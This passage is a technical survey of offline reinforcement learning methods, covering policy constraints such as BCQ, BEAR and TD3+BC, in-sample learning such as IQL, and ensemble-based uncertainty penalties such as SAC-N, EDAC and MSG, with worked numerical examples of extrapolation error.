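A conservative penalty makes wrong predictions for unseen actions harmless by lowering them. The alternative is to leave those predictions alone and never use them. If no unseen action enters a Bellman target and the policy never takes one, the critic can predict 1,000 or −1,000 for it without affecting training or behaviour. This also avoids distorting the values of recorded actions, whereas CQL lowered the value of a rare but well-documented action by 4.

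An algorithm can stay close to the recorded actions in two ways. A policy constraint keeps the actor near those actions, while the critic still evaluates whatever action the actor chooses. The constraint is only as good as its measure of closeness. In-sample learning trains the critic only on recorded state-action pairs. This keeps unseen actions out of the critic's targets by construction, but it leaves the problem of turning the critic into a policy.

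### Choosing among plausible actions

Fujimoto and colleagues followed their Hopper experiments with Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ). It builds on a rule for tables, in which the maximum in the Bellman target covers only actions that the dataset $\mathcal D$ contains in the next state. With step size $\eta$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal D} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

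"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" analyses finite problems in which every action has a fixed outcome. In these problems, a policy's value estimate is free of extrapolation error for every possible reward function exactly when the dataset contains every state-action pair the policy visits. One record per pair is enough, because a second would be identical. If the dataset consists of unbroken trajectories, Q-learning restricted to recorded pairs converges to the best policy that uses only those pairs. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. If outcomes are random, exact evaluation may need infinitely many records.

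The best policy made of recorded state-action pairs can be much better than any single recording. The maximum covers every action recorded in a state, whichever recording it comes from, so the rule can combine parts of different recordings.

The rule breaks down when states are continuous, because recorded states almost never repeat and a maximum over one action merely copies the log. BCQ therefore trains a generative model $G$ to produce actions like those recorded in similar states. The model is a *variational auto-encoder*, a network that learns to compress each recorded action into a few noisy numbers and rebuild it. Given a state and fresh random numbers, it outputs a new plausible action. BCQ draws $n$ such actions, lets a second network $\xi$ shift each by at most $\Phi$ in the direction the critic favours, and picks the one with the highest prediction:

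$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi(s,a_i)} Q\big(s,\,a_i + \xi(s,a_i)\big), \qquad a_i \sim G(s),\quad i = 1,\dots,n$$

With one candidate and $\Phi = 0$, this is close to behavioural cloning. As $n$ and $\Phi$ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

The small shift carries little risk in the single-state example, where the recorded actions stop at 0.4 and the critic continues in a straight line. At distance $d$ beyond the data, the critic's prediction is too high by $d^2$. With $\Phi = 0.05$, BCQ would pick 0.45, which the critic overestimates by only 0.0025. The true value of that action is 0.9975, higher than the 0.99 of the best recorded action.

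BCQ also trains two critics and builds the target from a weighted average of their predictions, with more weight on the lower one. Fujimoto and colleagues expect this to penalise unfamiliar next states, where the critics' predictions vary more, and so steer the policy towards states the data cover.

BCQ's value estimates stayed stable in the three Hopper experiments where DDPG had failed. Across all the test environments, it was the only method that matched or beat the policy that generated the data in every task. In a further task, the data were 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and with strong noise otherwise. BCQ learned a much better policy than the one that produced these steps. Behavioural cloning still did best on clean expert data.

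### Matching the support instead of the distribution

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that BCQ constrains the policy too much. They say it implicitly keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy, when staying within the behaviour policy's support would be enough.

A common measure of the distance between two distributions, the *KL divergence*, shows the difference. For a policy that always takes action $a$, its divergence from the behaviour policy is $\log(1/\beta(a))$. At the earlier junction, where $\beta$ turns left 99 times in 100, always turning left has a divergence of 0.01 and always turning right one of 4.6. If $\beta$ picks among ten actions at random, committing to any of them costs 2.3, so a tight limit forces the policy to go on acting almost at random, although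 the data document every action. A support constraint only requires

$$\pi(a|s) = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \beta(a|s) < \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the policy may always turn left or always turn right.

Kumar and colleagues derive a bound on how far the learned policy's value can end up from the best possible value. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the constraint allows. Their bound is

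$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta(\Pi)$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the largest one-step error of the critic under any allowed policy, averaged over the recorded states. $C(\Pi)$ measures how far the allowed policies can move away from the recorded states. It is 1 if only the behaviour policy is allowed, and it can be infinite if $\Pi$ includes actions outside the support. $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the most that the restriction can reduce the value in a single Bellman backup. Widening $\Pi$ raises $C$ and lowers $\Delta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multipliers are 9,900 and 100. The bound is too loose to predict scores, but it suggests why giving up some good actions may do less harm than admitting more error.

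The resulting algorithm, BEAR, has to enforce the constraint without knowing $\beta$. It compares a few actions $x$ from the data with a few actions $y$ from the policy, using the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Each bar is the average over all pairs of sampled actions, and $k$ is a similarity that falls with distance, such as a Gaussian (unrelated to the tangent kernel). With few samples, the MMD depends mainly on the range the two sets of actions cover and little on how often each action occurs, so limiting it acts roughly as a support constraint. In tests on Hopper and Walker2d, four samples did slightly better than ten. A KL constraint did worse than MMD on medium-quality data, even after careful tuning.

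When trained on a million transitions from a partly trained policy, BEAR scored much higher than BCQ, whose scores often tracked those of behaviour cloning. On random data, BCQ did poorly, while an unconstrained actor-critic method often did well. BEAR learned from random, medium and expert data, though its performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare twelve methods on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets. BCQ scores higher than BEAR on 13 of them, and BEAR leads only on random data for Walker2d. The comparison isn't clean, because they ran BCQ themselves but took BEAR's scores from an older table. Even so, the argument for matching the support is stronger than BEAR's results.

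### One extra term for the actor

A constraint needs neither a generative model nor a sampled discrepancy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, a standard online actor-critic method, and added an imitation term to the actor's objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_i |Q(s_i,a_i)|}$$

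They call the method TD3+BC and set $\alpha = 2.5$. A larger $\alpha$ weakens the regularisation here, the opposite of its effect in CQL. Their only other change is to rescale each feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *SelfBC* (2024) explains that the critic trains exactly as in TD3. Its target still uses the learned policy's next action, with a little noise added, and values that action at the lower of two critics' predictions. The critic is protected from unseen actions only because the actor rarely chooses them.

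The scaling in $\lambda$ divides by the average size of $Q$, which keeps the two terms comparable whatever the units of reward. For actions between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per component, whereas unscaled values might average 10 or 10,000 depending on those units.

In the single-state example, with recorded actions spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the average value is 0.90 and $\lambda$ is about 2.79. The imitation term pulls towards the average recorded action, 0.2. Beyond 0.4 the straight-line critic rises with slope 0.2, so the objective peaks where $0.2\lambda = 2(a - 0.2)$, at $a = 0.48$. That action is worth almost exactly 1. Maximising the same critic without the imitation term gives $a = 1$, which is worth 0.75.

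This result depends on the level of the values, which should not matter because the choice between actions depends on differences in value. If every value in the example were higher by 9, the task would be the same, but $\lambda$ would drop to 0.25 and the policy would settle at 0.26, which is worth 0.94 before the 9 is added.

The squared distance also works poorly when the data contain mixed behaviour. For the car whose log contains only sharp left and sharp right turns, driving straight into the obstacle minimises the average squared distance to the logged actions. The critic's term can push the policy to one side, but the imitation term pulls it back towards the middle. BCQ's generative model can produce either turn.

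Over 15 locomotion datasets, TD3+BC averaged 65.3, compared with 51.0 for CQL and 39.7 for cloning. The CQL code used in this comparison scored below CQL's published results, so part of that gap may not be real. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. It was weaker on random data, scoring 10.2 on the random HalfCheetah dataset compared with 21.7 for CQL. Without the imitation term, TD3 failed on everything except some of the random datasets. Varying $\alpha$ between 2 and 3 made almost no difference, but values of 1 and 4 lowered some scores.

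Fujimoto and Gu also found that, for every offline method they tested, a fully trained policy's worst episode often scored far below its average. Policies trained online varied much less. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies reach states missing from the data, which a constraint on actions does little to prevent.

### Learning the value of the recorded behaviour

In-sample learning removes the actor from the critic's training. The simplest version is offline SARSA, whose target uses the recorded next action. The critic therefore learns $Q^\beta$, the value of following the behaviour policy after the current action. The policy improves on that behaviour once, after the critic has finished training.

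Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that a single constrained improvement step of this kind beat the published results of iterative methods on a large part of D4RL and was less sensitive to hyperparameters. They argue that iterative methods did worse because evaluating a policy from another policy's data has high variance, and repeatedly optimising against those evaluations magnifies that variance.

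A single step of policy improvement can also miss a good policy even when the data contain every action it needs. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 0.4 at once or walk to a junction. In the data, the robot takes the path to a reward of 1 on 10% of its visits to the junction and gets nothing on the rest. Ignoring discounting, the walk is worth 0.1 under $Q^\beta$, so the improved policy takes the 0.4. A learner that improved the choice at the junction first would assign the walk a value of 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that one step does well partly because the benchmark's environments and behaviour policies suit it.

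Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, apply the idea to problems with a few discrete actions. Their critic learns $Q^\beta$ with no maximum anywhere in training, and the finished policy simply takes the action with the highest prediction. This breaks the feedback loop, but it still compares recorded actions with unseen ones, whose values are extrapolated. They therefore add a ranking loss during training, which pushes other actions below the recorded one by a margin $m$:

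$$w(s)\sum_{a'\neq a}\max\big(Q(s,a') - Q(s,a) + m,\; 0\big)^2, \qquad w(s) = \exp\big(2(\hat V(s) - \bar V)\big)$$

$\hat V(s)$ is the discounted reward that followed $s$ in the recording, and $\bar V$ is its average over the data. Without the weight $w$, the loss would favour whatever the dataset contains most often. The weight makes a recording whose discounted reward was 1 above average count about 55 times as much as one whose reward was 1 below. The loss reaches zero once the recorded action's value exceeds the others by the margin, whereas CQL's penalty has no such stopping point. Gulcehre and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results on an Atari benchmark in 2021, with overestimates smaller by orders of magnitude.

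### Implicit Q-learning and the expectile

The junction example calls for a critic that values the best recorded action in the next state instead of the average one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced a way to approximate that maximum without evaluating any unseen action. The method, IQL, trains a second network $V(s)$ on recorded pairs with a lopsided squared loss:

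$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big], \qquad L_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf 1\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2$$

The squared error is multiplied by $\tau$ when $V$ is below the action's value and by $1-\tau$ when it is above. With $\tau = 0.9$, an underestimate is penalised nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so $V$ settles near the top of the recorded actions' values. The minimiser is called the *expectile*. The critic is then fitted to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared loss.

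Take two equally frequent actions, worth 0 and 1. A prediction $v$ between them has the expected loss

$$\tfrac12(1-\tau)\,v^2 + \tfrac12\,\tau\,(1-v)^2$$

The derivative of the loss is zero when $(1-\tau)v = \tau(1-v)$, so $v = \tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is symmetric and gives the mean, 0.5. With $\tau = 0.9$, the expectile is 0.9, between the mean and the maximum, and it approaches 1 as $\tau$ does.

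The expectile also depends on how often the better action occurs. If its share of the data is $p$, the same calculation gives $v = \tau p / (\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p))$.

| Share of the action worth 1 | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.7$ | $\tau = 0.9$ | $\tau = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The better path accounts for 10% of the recorded actions at the junction. With $\tau = 0.9$, IQL values the junction at 0.5 and correctly prefers it to the immediate 0.4, but with $\tau = 0.7$ it wrongly prefers the 0.4, as a single improvement step does. However, as raising $\tau$ moves $V$ closer to the maximum, $V$ increasingly reflects recorded actions whose values the critic overestimates. The bias of a noisy maximum therefore returns, though only among actions with data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning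 For Economics* (2026) gives 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and resisting noise.

A single network trained with the lopsided loss would be simpler, but it would overvalue actions that sometimes turn out well by chance. If an action leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 0.9, although its average reward is 0.5. In IQL the critic averages over outcomes, and only $V$, which compares actions, is trained with the lopsided loss.

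When states are continuous, each state has only one recorded action, and the expectile of a single value is that value. IQL still works because the network $V$ can't fit every state separately, so in effect it takes the expectile over similar states. IQL therefore still depends on generalisation, but only between recorded state-action pairs.

IQL's clearest advantage is in tasks that require stitching. In Kim and Oh's comparison, it did far better than TD3+BC in AntMaze but scored almost the same on locomotion. Locomotion seems to need little more than a single policy improvement step, since the one-step method scores higher than IQL on six of the 15 locomotion datasets in Chen and Chen's table.

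### From an in-sample critic to a policy

IQL's critic needs no actor, but a robot does. IQL derives one by *advantage-weighted regression*, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with values above $V$:

$$\min_\pi\; -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\exp\big(\kappa\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)\,\log \pi(a|s)\Big]$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this is plain behavioural cloning. With $\kappa = 3$, an action whose estimated value is 0.5 above $V$ has a weight of 4.5, and one whose value is 0.5 below has a weight of 0.22. This step also evaluates the critic only at recorded state-action pairs, as *HOFLON* (2025) notes in applying IQL to industrial process control.

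A policy $\pi$ fitted to the logged actions can still produce actions the log doesn't contain. If $\pi$ is a single bell curve and the log contains sharp left and sharp right turns of equal value, the best fit is centred on driving straight ahead.

The other common way is to train an actor to maximise the critic's prediction, with an imitation term as in TD3+BC. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists both as options for IQL. This training does evaluate the critic at unseen actions. Even critics trained with SARSA predicted the highest values for actions at the edge of the permitted range, so in-sample training alone doesn't make a critic safe to search. The imitation term has to keep the actor close to the actions in the data. The damage is limited because the actor's choices never enter a Bellman target, so the errors can't accumulate. *Is One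 Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) studies this step by itself, keeping the base algorithm's value learning and examining only how the actor improves.

### Poor data and missing actions

Keeping a policy close to poor data holds it back even if the critic is perfect. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this on a problem with one decision and two-dimensional actions. The true value is $-\|a\|^2$, so the best action is $(0,0)$. The 10,000 recorded actions scatter around $(2,2)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. TD3+BC stopped short of the best action with each of three forms of the imitation term.

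The average size of $Q$ over these data is 10, so the usual $\alpha = 2.5$ gives $\lambda = 0.25$, and the squared-distance objective peaks at $(2,2)/(1+\lambda) = (1.6, 1.6)$. That action is worth −5.1, compared with −8 for the average recorded action and 0 for the best. Yet about 27 of the 10,000 recorded actions should lie within 0.5 of the best one. A support constraint would permit these actions and advantage weighting would favour them, so defenders of staying with the data blame the distance measure rather than the principle.

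A simpler reply is to weaken the constraint, but the right strength depends on the data. In Chen and Chen's experiments on medium data for HalfCheetah, scores rose as they weakened the constraint by increasing $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 25. On expert data, values of 10 and above made performance much worse. Someone who has only logged data can't choose $\alpha$ this way, because measuring the scores requires running the policy.

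No form of constraint or in-sample learning can identify a better action that is missing from the dataset. In the single-state example, the best action available to a policy confined to recorded actions is 0.4, although 0.5 is the best overall. Defenders reply that the data contain no evidence for 0.5 that isn't also evidence for 1. The straight-line critic correctly rates 0.5 above 0.4, but it also rates 1 above 0.5. Accepting the first prediction and rejecting the second requires an assumption about how far to trust a trend, which BCQ makes by fixing $\Phi$.

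### Combining the constraint with value regularisation

Some recent work puts the imitation term into the critic's target. Chen and Chen do so in a method they call mildly conservative regularised evaluation (MCRE). After collecting terms, their target for a recorded pair is

$$(1-\rho\gamma)\,y + \rho\gamma\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \gamma\,\omega\,(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

where $y$ is the ordinary Bellman target, $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the imitation term. The middle term pulls the target towards the critic's current prediction for the policy's own action. With $y = 60.4$, $Q(s,\pi(s)) = 50$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\rho = 0.2$, $\omega = 2$ and a distance of 0.5 between the two actions, the target is 57.8.

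The imitation term lowers the value of the recorded action $a$ whenever the policy prefers a different action. If the values were stored in a table, the term would leave the value of the policy's action unchanged, so departing from the data would look better by comparison. This reading fits a theorem by Chen and Chen, who prove that without sampling error, the learned value of each state under the policy equals the true value for any $\omega$. Any benefit must therefore come from the network, where shared weights lower the predictions for both actions.

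Their algorithm, MCRQ, combines this target with TD3+BC's actor and has the highest average among the twelve methods in their table. The settings make it hard to attribute this result to the new target. $\rho$ is 0 on 10 of the 15 datasets and between 0.1 and 0.3 on the other five, where the error bounds at $\gamma = 0.99$ require it to be below about 0.005. On medium data for HalfCheetah, $\rho$ and $\omega$ are both 0, so MCRQ is TD3+BC with $\alpha$ raised to 25. That change alone took the score from 0.34 to 1, on a scale where the worst of the twelve methods scores 0 and the best scores 1. In their ablations, the larger values of $\omega$ consistently lowered performance.

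In *Mitigating OOD overoptimism via in-sample value function in offline reinforcement learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that in-sample methods give up the network's ability to generalise. Their method, In-sample Expectile Value Regularization (IEVR), keeps ordinary Bellman updates for recorded actions and uses an expectile value, learned as in IQL, to restrain predictions for unseen ones. They report significant improvements over existing methods across a range of D4RL tasks.

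In the single-state example, the expectile of the recorded values at $\tau = 0.9$ is about 0.95. If training held the predictions for unseen actions at that level, the predicted value of action 1 would drop from 1.11 to 0.95, safely below the best recorded value of 0.99. MCQ's target for action 1 was 0.99, which left almost no margin. But the prediction for the best action, 0.5, would also be held at 0.95, so the policy would stay at 0.4. The margin would depend on the data too, since the expectile falls well below the best recorded value when good actions are rare.

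## The case for penalising uncertainty with ensembles

IEVR would hold the predictions for actions 0.5 and 1 at the same level, although 0.5 is just beyond the recorded actions and 1 is far beyond them. Supporters of uncertainty penalties would lower each prediction only as much as there is reason to doubt it. An unseen action very similar to recorded ones would then keep most of its predicted value, and the policy could still choose it.

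An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, object that earlier methods discourage unseen actions whether they are good or bad. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar complaint about CQL. They model their penalty on one from the theory of linear problems. In the tabular case, that penalty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state-action pair with $n$ records, so the rare action in the CQL example, which has 100,000 records, would receive about 0.3% of the penalty for an action with one record.

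Robot torques almost never repeat, so counting how often each one appears in the data cannot measure uncertainty. The usual substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of critics that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Where their predictions differ widely, the data probably provide little information about the true value.

### Why critics disagree away from the data

The neural tangent kernel gives a precise reason for the disagreement. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, analyse ensembles in the NTK regime, where every critic of a given architecture has the same kernel $k$. Let $X$ be the recorded pairs, $y$ their targets and $f_i^0$ the function that critic $i$ computes before training. After training to convergence, its prediction at a new input $x$ is

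$$f_i(x) = c(x)\,y + \big[f_i^0(x) - c(x)\,f_i^0(X)\big], \qquad c(x) = k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}$$

At a recorded pair, $c(x)$ picks out that pair's target and the bracketed term is zero, so all the critics agree. Elsewhere, the bracketed term is the part of the random initial function that training could not remove, which differs from critic to critic.

In a simple example, critics have the form $wa + b$, with $w$ and $b$ initially drawn from standard normal distributions, and are trained on a single recorded action at 0.4. After training, the standard deviation of their predictions is 0 at 0.4, 0.09 at 0.5 and 0.56 at 1. This uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded action, as the argument requires. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern with ten neural networks trained on 60 points in a plane, where the spread of predictions rose smoothly with distance from the data.

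### What the minimum of N critics subtracts

Many methods already train two critics and use the lower prediction. An and colleagues tested how far this goes by itself. They took soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions, and raised the number of critics from 2 to $N$. Apart from SAC's bonus for varied actions, the Bellman target in their method, SAC-N, is

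$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j \leq N} Q_{\theta'_j}(s',a')$$

and the actor maximises the lowest prediction too.

For two critics, the minimum is the average of the predictions minus half the gap between them. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the minimum falls below the mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\sigma$. Larger ensembles subtract more:

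| Number of critics | 2 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations subtracted, on average | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 3.04 |

Taking the minimum over an ensemble's predictions lowers the value estimate on average, just as taking the maximum over noisy predictions raises it. The penalty is the spread of the predictions times a multiplier that is the same for every action, so actions with a larger spread are penalised more. On the HalfCheetah medium dataset, An and colleagues found that random actions had a larger spread than the behaviour policy's actions and received a much larger penalty throughout training.

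SAC-N averaged 84.5 on 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 73.7 for CQL, which was rerun for the comparison, and 16.2 for SAC with two critics. The gains were largest on the weaker data. On the Hopper medium dataset, for example, SAC-N scored 100.3 and CQL 61.9. SAC-N's policies also chose actions from a wider range around the recorded ones than CQL's did. Giving CQL more critics did not produce the same benefit. With 100 critics, its score on Hopper medium fell to 43.7.

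The weakness of taking the minimum is that the penalty grows slowly with the number of critics. Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles the multiplier on the ensemble's standard deviation, yet SAC-N used 500 critics on several of the Hopper datasets.

### Aligned gradients and forced diversity

An and colleagues traced this appetite for critics to the slopes of the critics at recorded actions. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of critic $j$ with respect to the action, scaled to length 1. If the critics agree at the recorded action $a$, their variance a short distance $t$ away, in the direction of a unit vector $v$, is

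$$\mathrm{Var}_j\big[Q_j(s, a+tv)\big] \approx t^2\, v^\top \mathrm{Var}(g_j)\, v$$

If all the gradients point nearly the same way, this variance is small in at least one direction, and taking the minimum over the critics barely lowers the values of unseen actions in that direction. When the least aligned pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of $1-\epsilon$, the variance in the weakest direction is at most $t^2\epsilon(N-1)/(Nd)$ for actions with $d$ components. With ten critics, three action components and a smallest cosine similarity of 0.98, the standard deviation in that direction is at most $0.077t$. If the gradients were spread evenly over all directions, it would be $0.58t$, more than seven times as large.

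Their second method, EDAC, therefore adds a term to the critics' loss that pushes the gradients apart:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1} \sum_{i \neq j} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

The critics can still give the recorded action the same value, because only their slopes have to differ. An and colleagues also tried increasing the variance of the values themselves. On expert data for Walker2d, this either made the values explode or pushed them far too low.

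| | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Critics for HalfCheetah | 10 | 10 |
| Critics for Walker2d | 20, or 100 on expert data | 10 |
| Critics for Hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 |
| Average score, 18 datasets | 84.5 | 85.2 |

On Hopper, with 50 critics and medium data, adding the diversity term with weight $\eta = 0.5$ raised the score from 7.3 to 102.2. On random data, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 5 lowered the score from 25.3 to 1.9, probably because random actions cover the whole range, so the data already determine the slopes and forcing the critics apart makes them fit worse. The best $\eta$ also varied between tasks, from at most 5 for locomotion to 1,000 for the pen task with human demonstrations, where EDAC scored 52.1 and SAC-N 9.5. Like $\alpha$ in TD3+BC, $\eta$ is hard to choose from logged data alone.

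### Shared or independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all their critics on one shared target, which Ghasemipour and colleagues regard as a basic mistake. If every critic has the same target, they all learn the same value for the recorded state-action pair, however uncertain the next action's value was. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) had trained each critic on its own target to avoid losing uncertainty between steps. With separate targets, the critics' disagreement about future value carries back to their estimates for earlier decisions.

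A shared target can even turn the penalty into a bonus. Let $C$ be the matrix whose rows are $c(x)$ for the pairs that enter the targets, and let $e$ be the vector of random leftovers in the brackets above. Write $B = I + \gamma C + \dots + \gamma^t C^t$ for the effect of repeated backups. With the mean minus one standard deviation as the cautious estimate, Ghasemipour and colleagues derive these penalties:

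$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Be)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]}$$

The squares and roots apply to each entry separately. A standard deviation can't be negative, so independent targets never produce a bonus. The shared version may produce one, because it multiplies positive numbers by $B$, which may have negative entries.

Suppose the critics have a spread of 1 at an unseen pair $p$ and 3 at another unseen pair $q$, and the value at $q$ enters the target of a recorded pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a shared penalty equal to the spread lowers that target by 2.97. If the kernel makes the prediction at $p$ move half as far in the opposite direction, that prediction rises by 1.49. Subtracting $p$'s own spread of 1 still leaves it 0.49 higher than with no penalty. With independent targets, the uncertainty at $q$ would instead widen the spread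 at $p$ to about 1.8, provided the two errors are independent.

Ghasemipour and colleagues drew 1,000 random problems with linear critics to see whether such cases are contrived. In 221 of them, the shared penalty was a bonus for at least one state-action pair.

MSG gives each critic its own target and trains the actor on the critics' mean minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. Taking the minimum over critics would require nearly 20,000 of them to subtract 4 standard deviations. Over the six AntMaze datasets, MSG averaged 83.6 with 64 critics and 74.4 with 4, while IQL averaged 63.0. Ensemble size mattered most in the large mazes, where one score rose from 46.8 to 72.6 with the larger ensemble. Versions with shared targets, which differ from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely in AntMaze at both ensemble sizes.

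The evidence on locomotion is mixed. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a shared minimum matched MSG with 4 critics but became much worse with 64 on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues got excellent scores from a shared minimum with far more critics, but they chose the number of critics for each robot and trained for three million steps, so differences in tuning may explain the conflict. The formula above also applies to the mean minus a standard deviation, not to the minimum. The case for independent targets is strong, though, for tasks that require stitching.

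### When all the critics are wrong together

The spread measures how much the critics differ from each other, which may differ from how far they are from the true value. In the formula for a trained critic, the term $c(x)\,y$ is the same for every member of the ensemble, so an error in that term does not affect the spread.

The critics of the form $wa + b$ disagreed at action 1 after training on one recorded action. With a second recorded action at 0.3, only one straight line passes through both recorded values. Every critic converges to that line and predicts 1.17 at action 1, the same overestimate as in the earlier example. The spread of their predictions is zero, so a penalty proportional to the spread cannot correct the error.

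ReLU networks are more flexible than a line, so their slopes can differ a little. Suppose the critics continue the running example with slopes that average 0.25 and have a standard deviation of 0.03. Their predictions at action 1 then average 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.018. A penalty would have to subtract more than 8 standard deviations to bring that average below 0.99, the value of the best recorded action. The minimum of 500 critics would be about 1.09, and an ensemble would need over $10^{16}$ critics for its minimum to fall below 0.99. Even MSG's stronger setting would leave the prediction slightly above 0.99.

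Supporters of ensembles accept that this can happen. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that network architectures can be "fundamentally biased", and found that ensembles alone could fail on expert data, which contain no examples of bad actions. One answer is EDAC's diversity term, which pushes the critics to slope in different directions at the recorded actions. It works best where the data don't determine the slopes. In the running example, the recorded values rise steadily up to 0.4, so critics that fit them well can't be made to slope downwards there.

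Osband and colleagues propose random priors. Each critic's output is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network $p_k$, and training adjusts the trainable network so that the sum fits the data. They designed the method for online exploration, where an ensemble trained on data without rewards may predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore. In offline learning, the same agreement among the critics would remove the penalty.

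Random priors can solve the running example. Let the fixed part be $p_k(a) = h_k a^2$, with $h_k$ random around 0, and let the trainable part continue in a straight line beyond 0.4. At distance $d$ from the data, the sum is

$$0.99 + 0.2d + h_k d^2$$

If $h_k$ has a standard deviation of 1, subtracting one standard deviation gives $0.99 + 0.2d - d^2$. This happens to be the true value, and the policy picks 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the penalised value keeps rising and the policy picks 1. The scale of the prior can't be determined from the dataset. It amounts to an assumption about how sharply values can bend where there are no data.

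Bai and colleagues instead train the critics on unseen actions directly. Their method, PBRL, subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation $U$ from the next value in each ordinary target. They found this insufficient on its own, because it does not directly train the predictions for unseen actions. PBRL therefore also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states and gives each critic the target

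$$Q_k(s,a) - z\,U(s,a)$$

for them, with a floor at zero. The multiplier $z$ starts large and shrinks during training. Where the critics disagree, the prediction keeps falling, and where they agree, it stays put. That is gentler than CQL's penalty, but it doesn't answer the objection in its pure form. If every critic predicts 1.17, then $U$ is zero and the target is 1.17.

MSG's optional extra term, a CQL-style penalty on the policy's actions, lowers predictions even when the critics agree, because its strength doesn't depend on the spread of their predictions. Ghasemipour and colleagues used it for five of the six AntMaze results with 64 critics, so those five scores come from both the ensemble and the conservative penalty.

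### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) modifies PBRL by estimating how common each sampled action is in the data and penalising only the uncommon ones. It also adjusts the penalty weights during training, by minimising each weight times the average absolute gap between target and prediction. If the gap is treated as a constant, the derivative of this product with respect to the weight is never negative, so the rule can only lower the weights. This is more like an automatic version of PBRL's shrinking multiplier than a penalty that can tighten again when errors grow.

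Wang and colleagues' method, DURL, averaged 84.5 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 75.0 for PBRL. Filtering out the common actions alone raised PBRL to 79.2 and CQL from 66.7 to 75.9, so part of the gain has little to do with uncertainty. They did not include EDAC, whose published scores on the same 15 datasets average 82.9 after three times as many training steps.

*Boosting Extrapolation Capabilities in Model-free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines independent training with diverse gradients. Its method, EBORL, separates the critics' gradients at unseen state-action pairs, covering unfamiliar states as well as actions, whereas EDAC separates them at recorded pairs. The paper reports strong D4RL results with fewer critics and less computation. Because EBORL separates the gradients where there are no data, it avoids interfering with the critics' fit to the data, a problem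 that may have hurt EDAC on random data.

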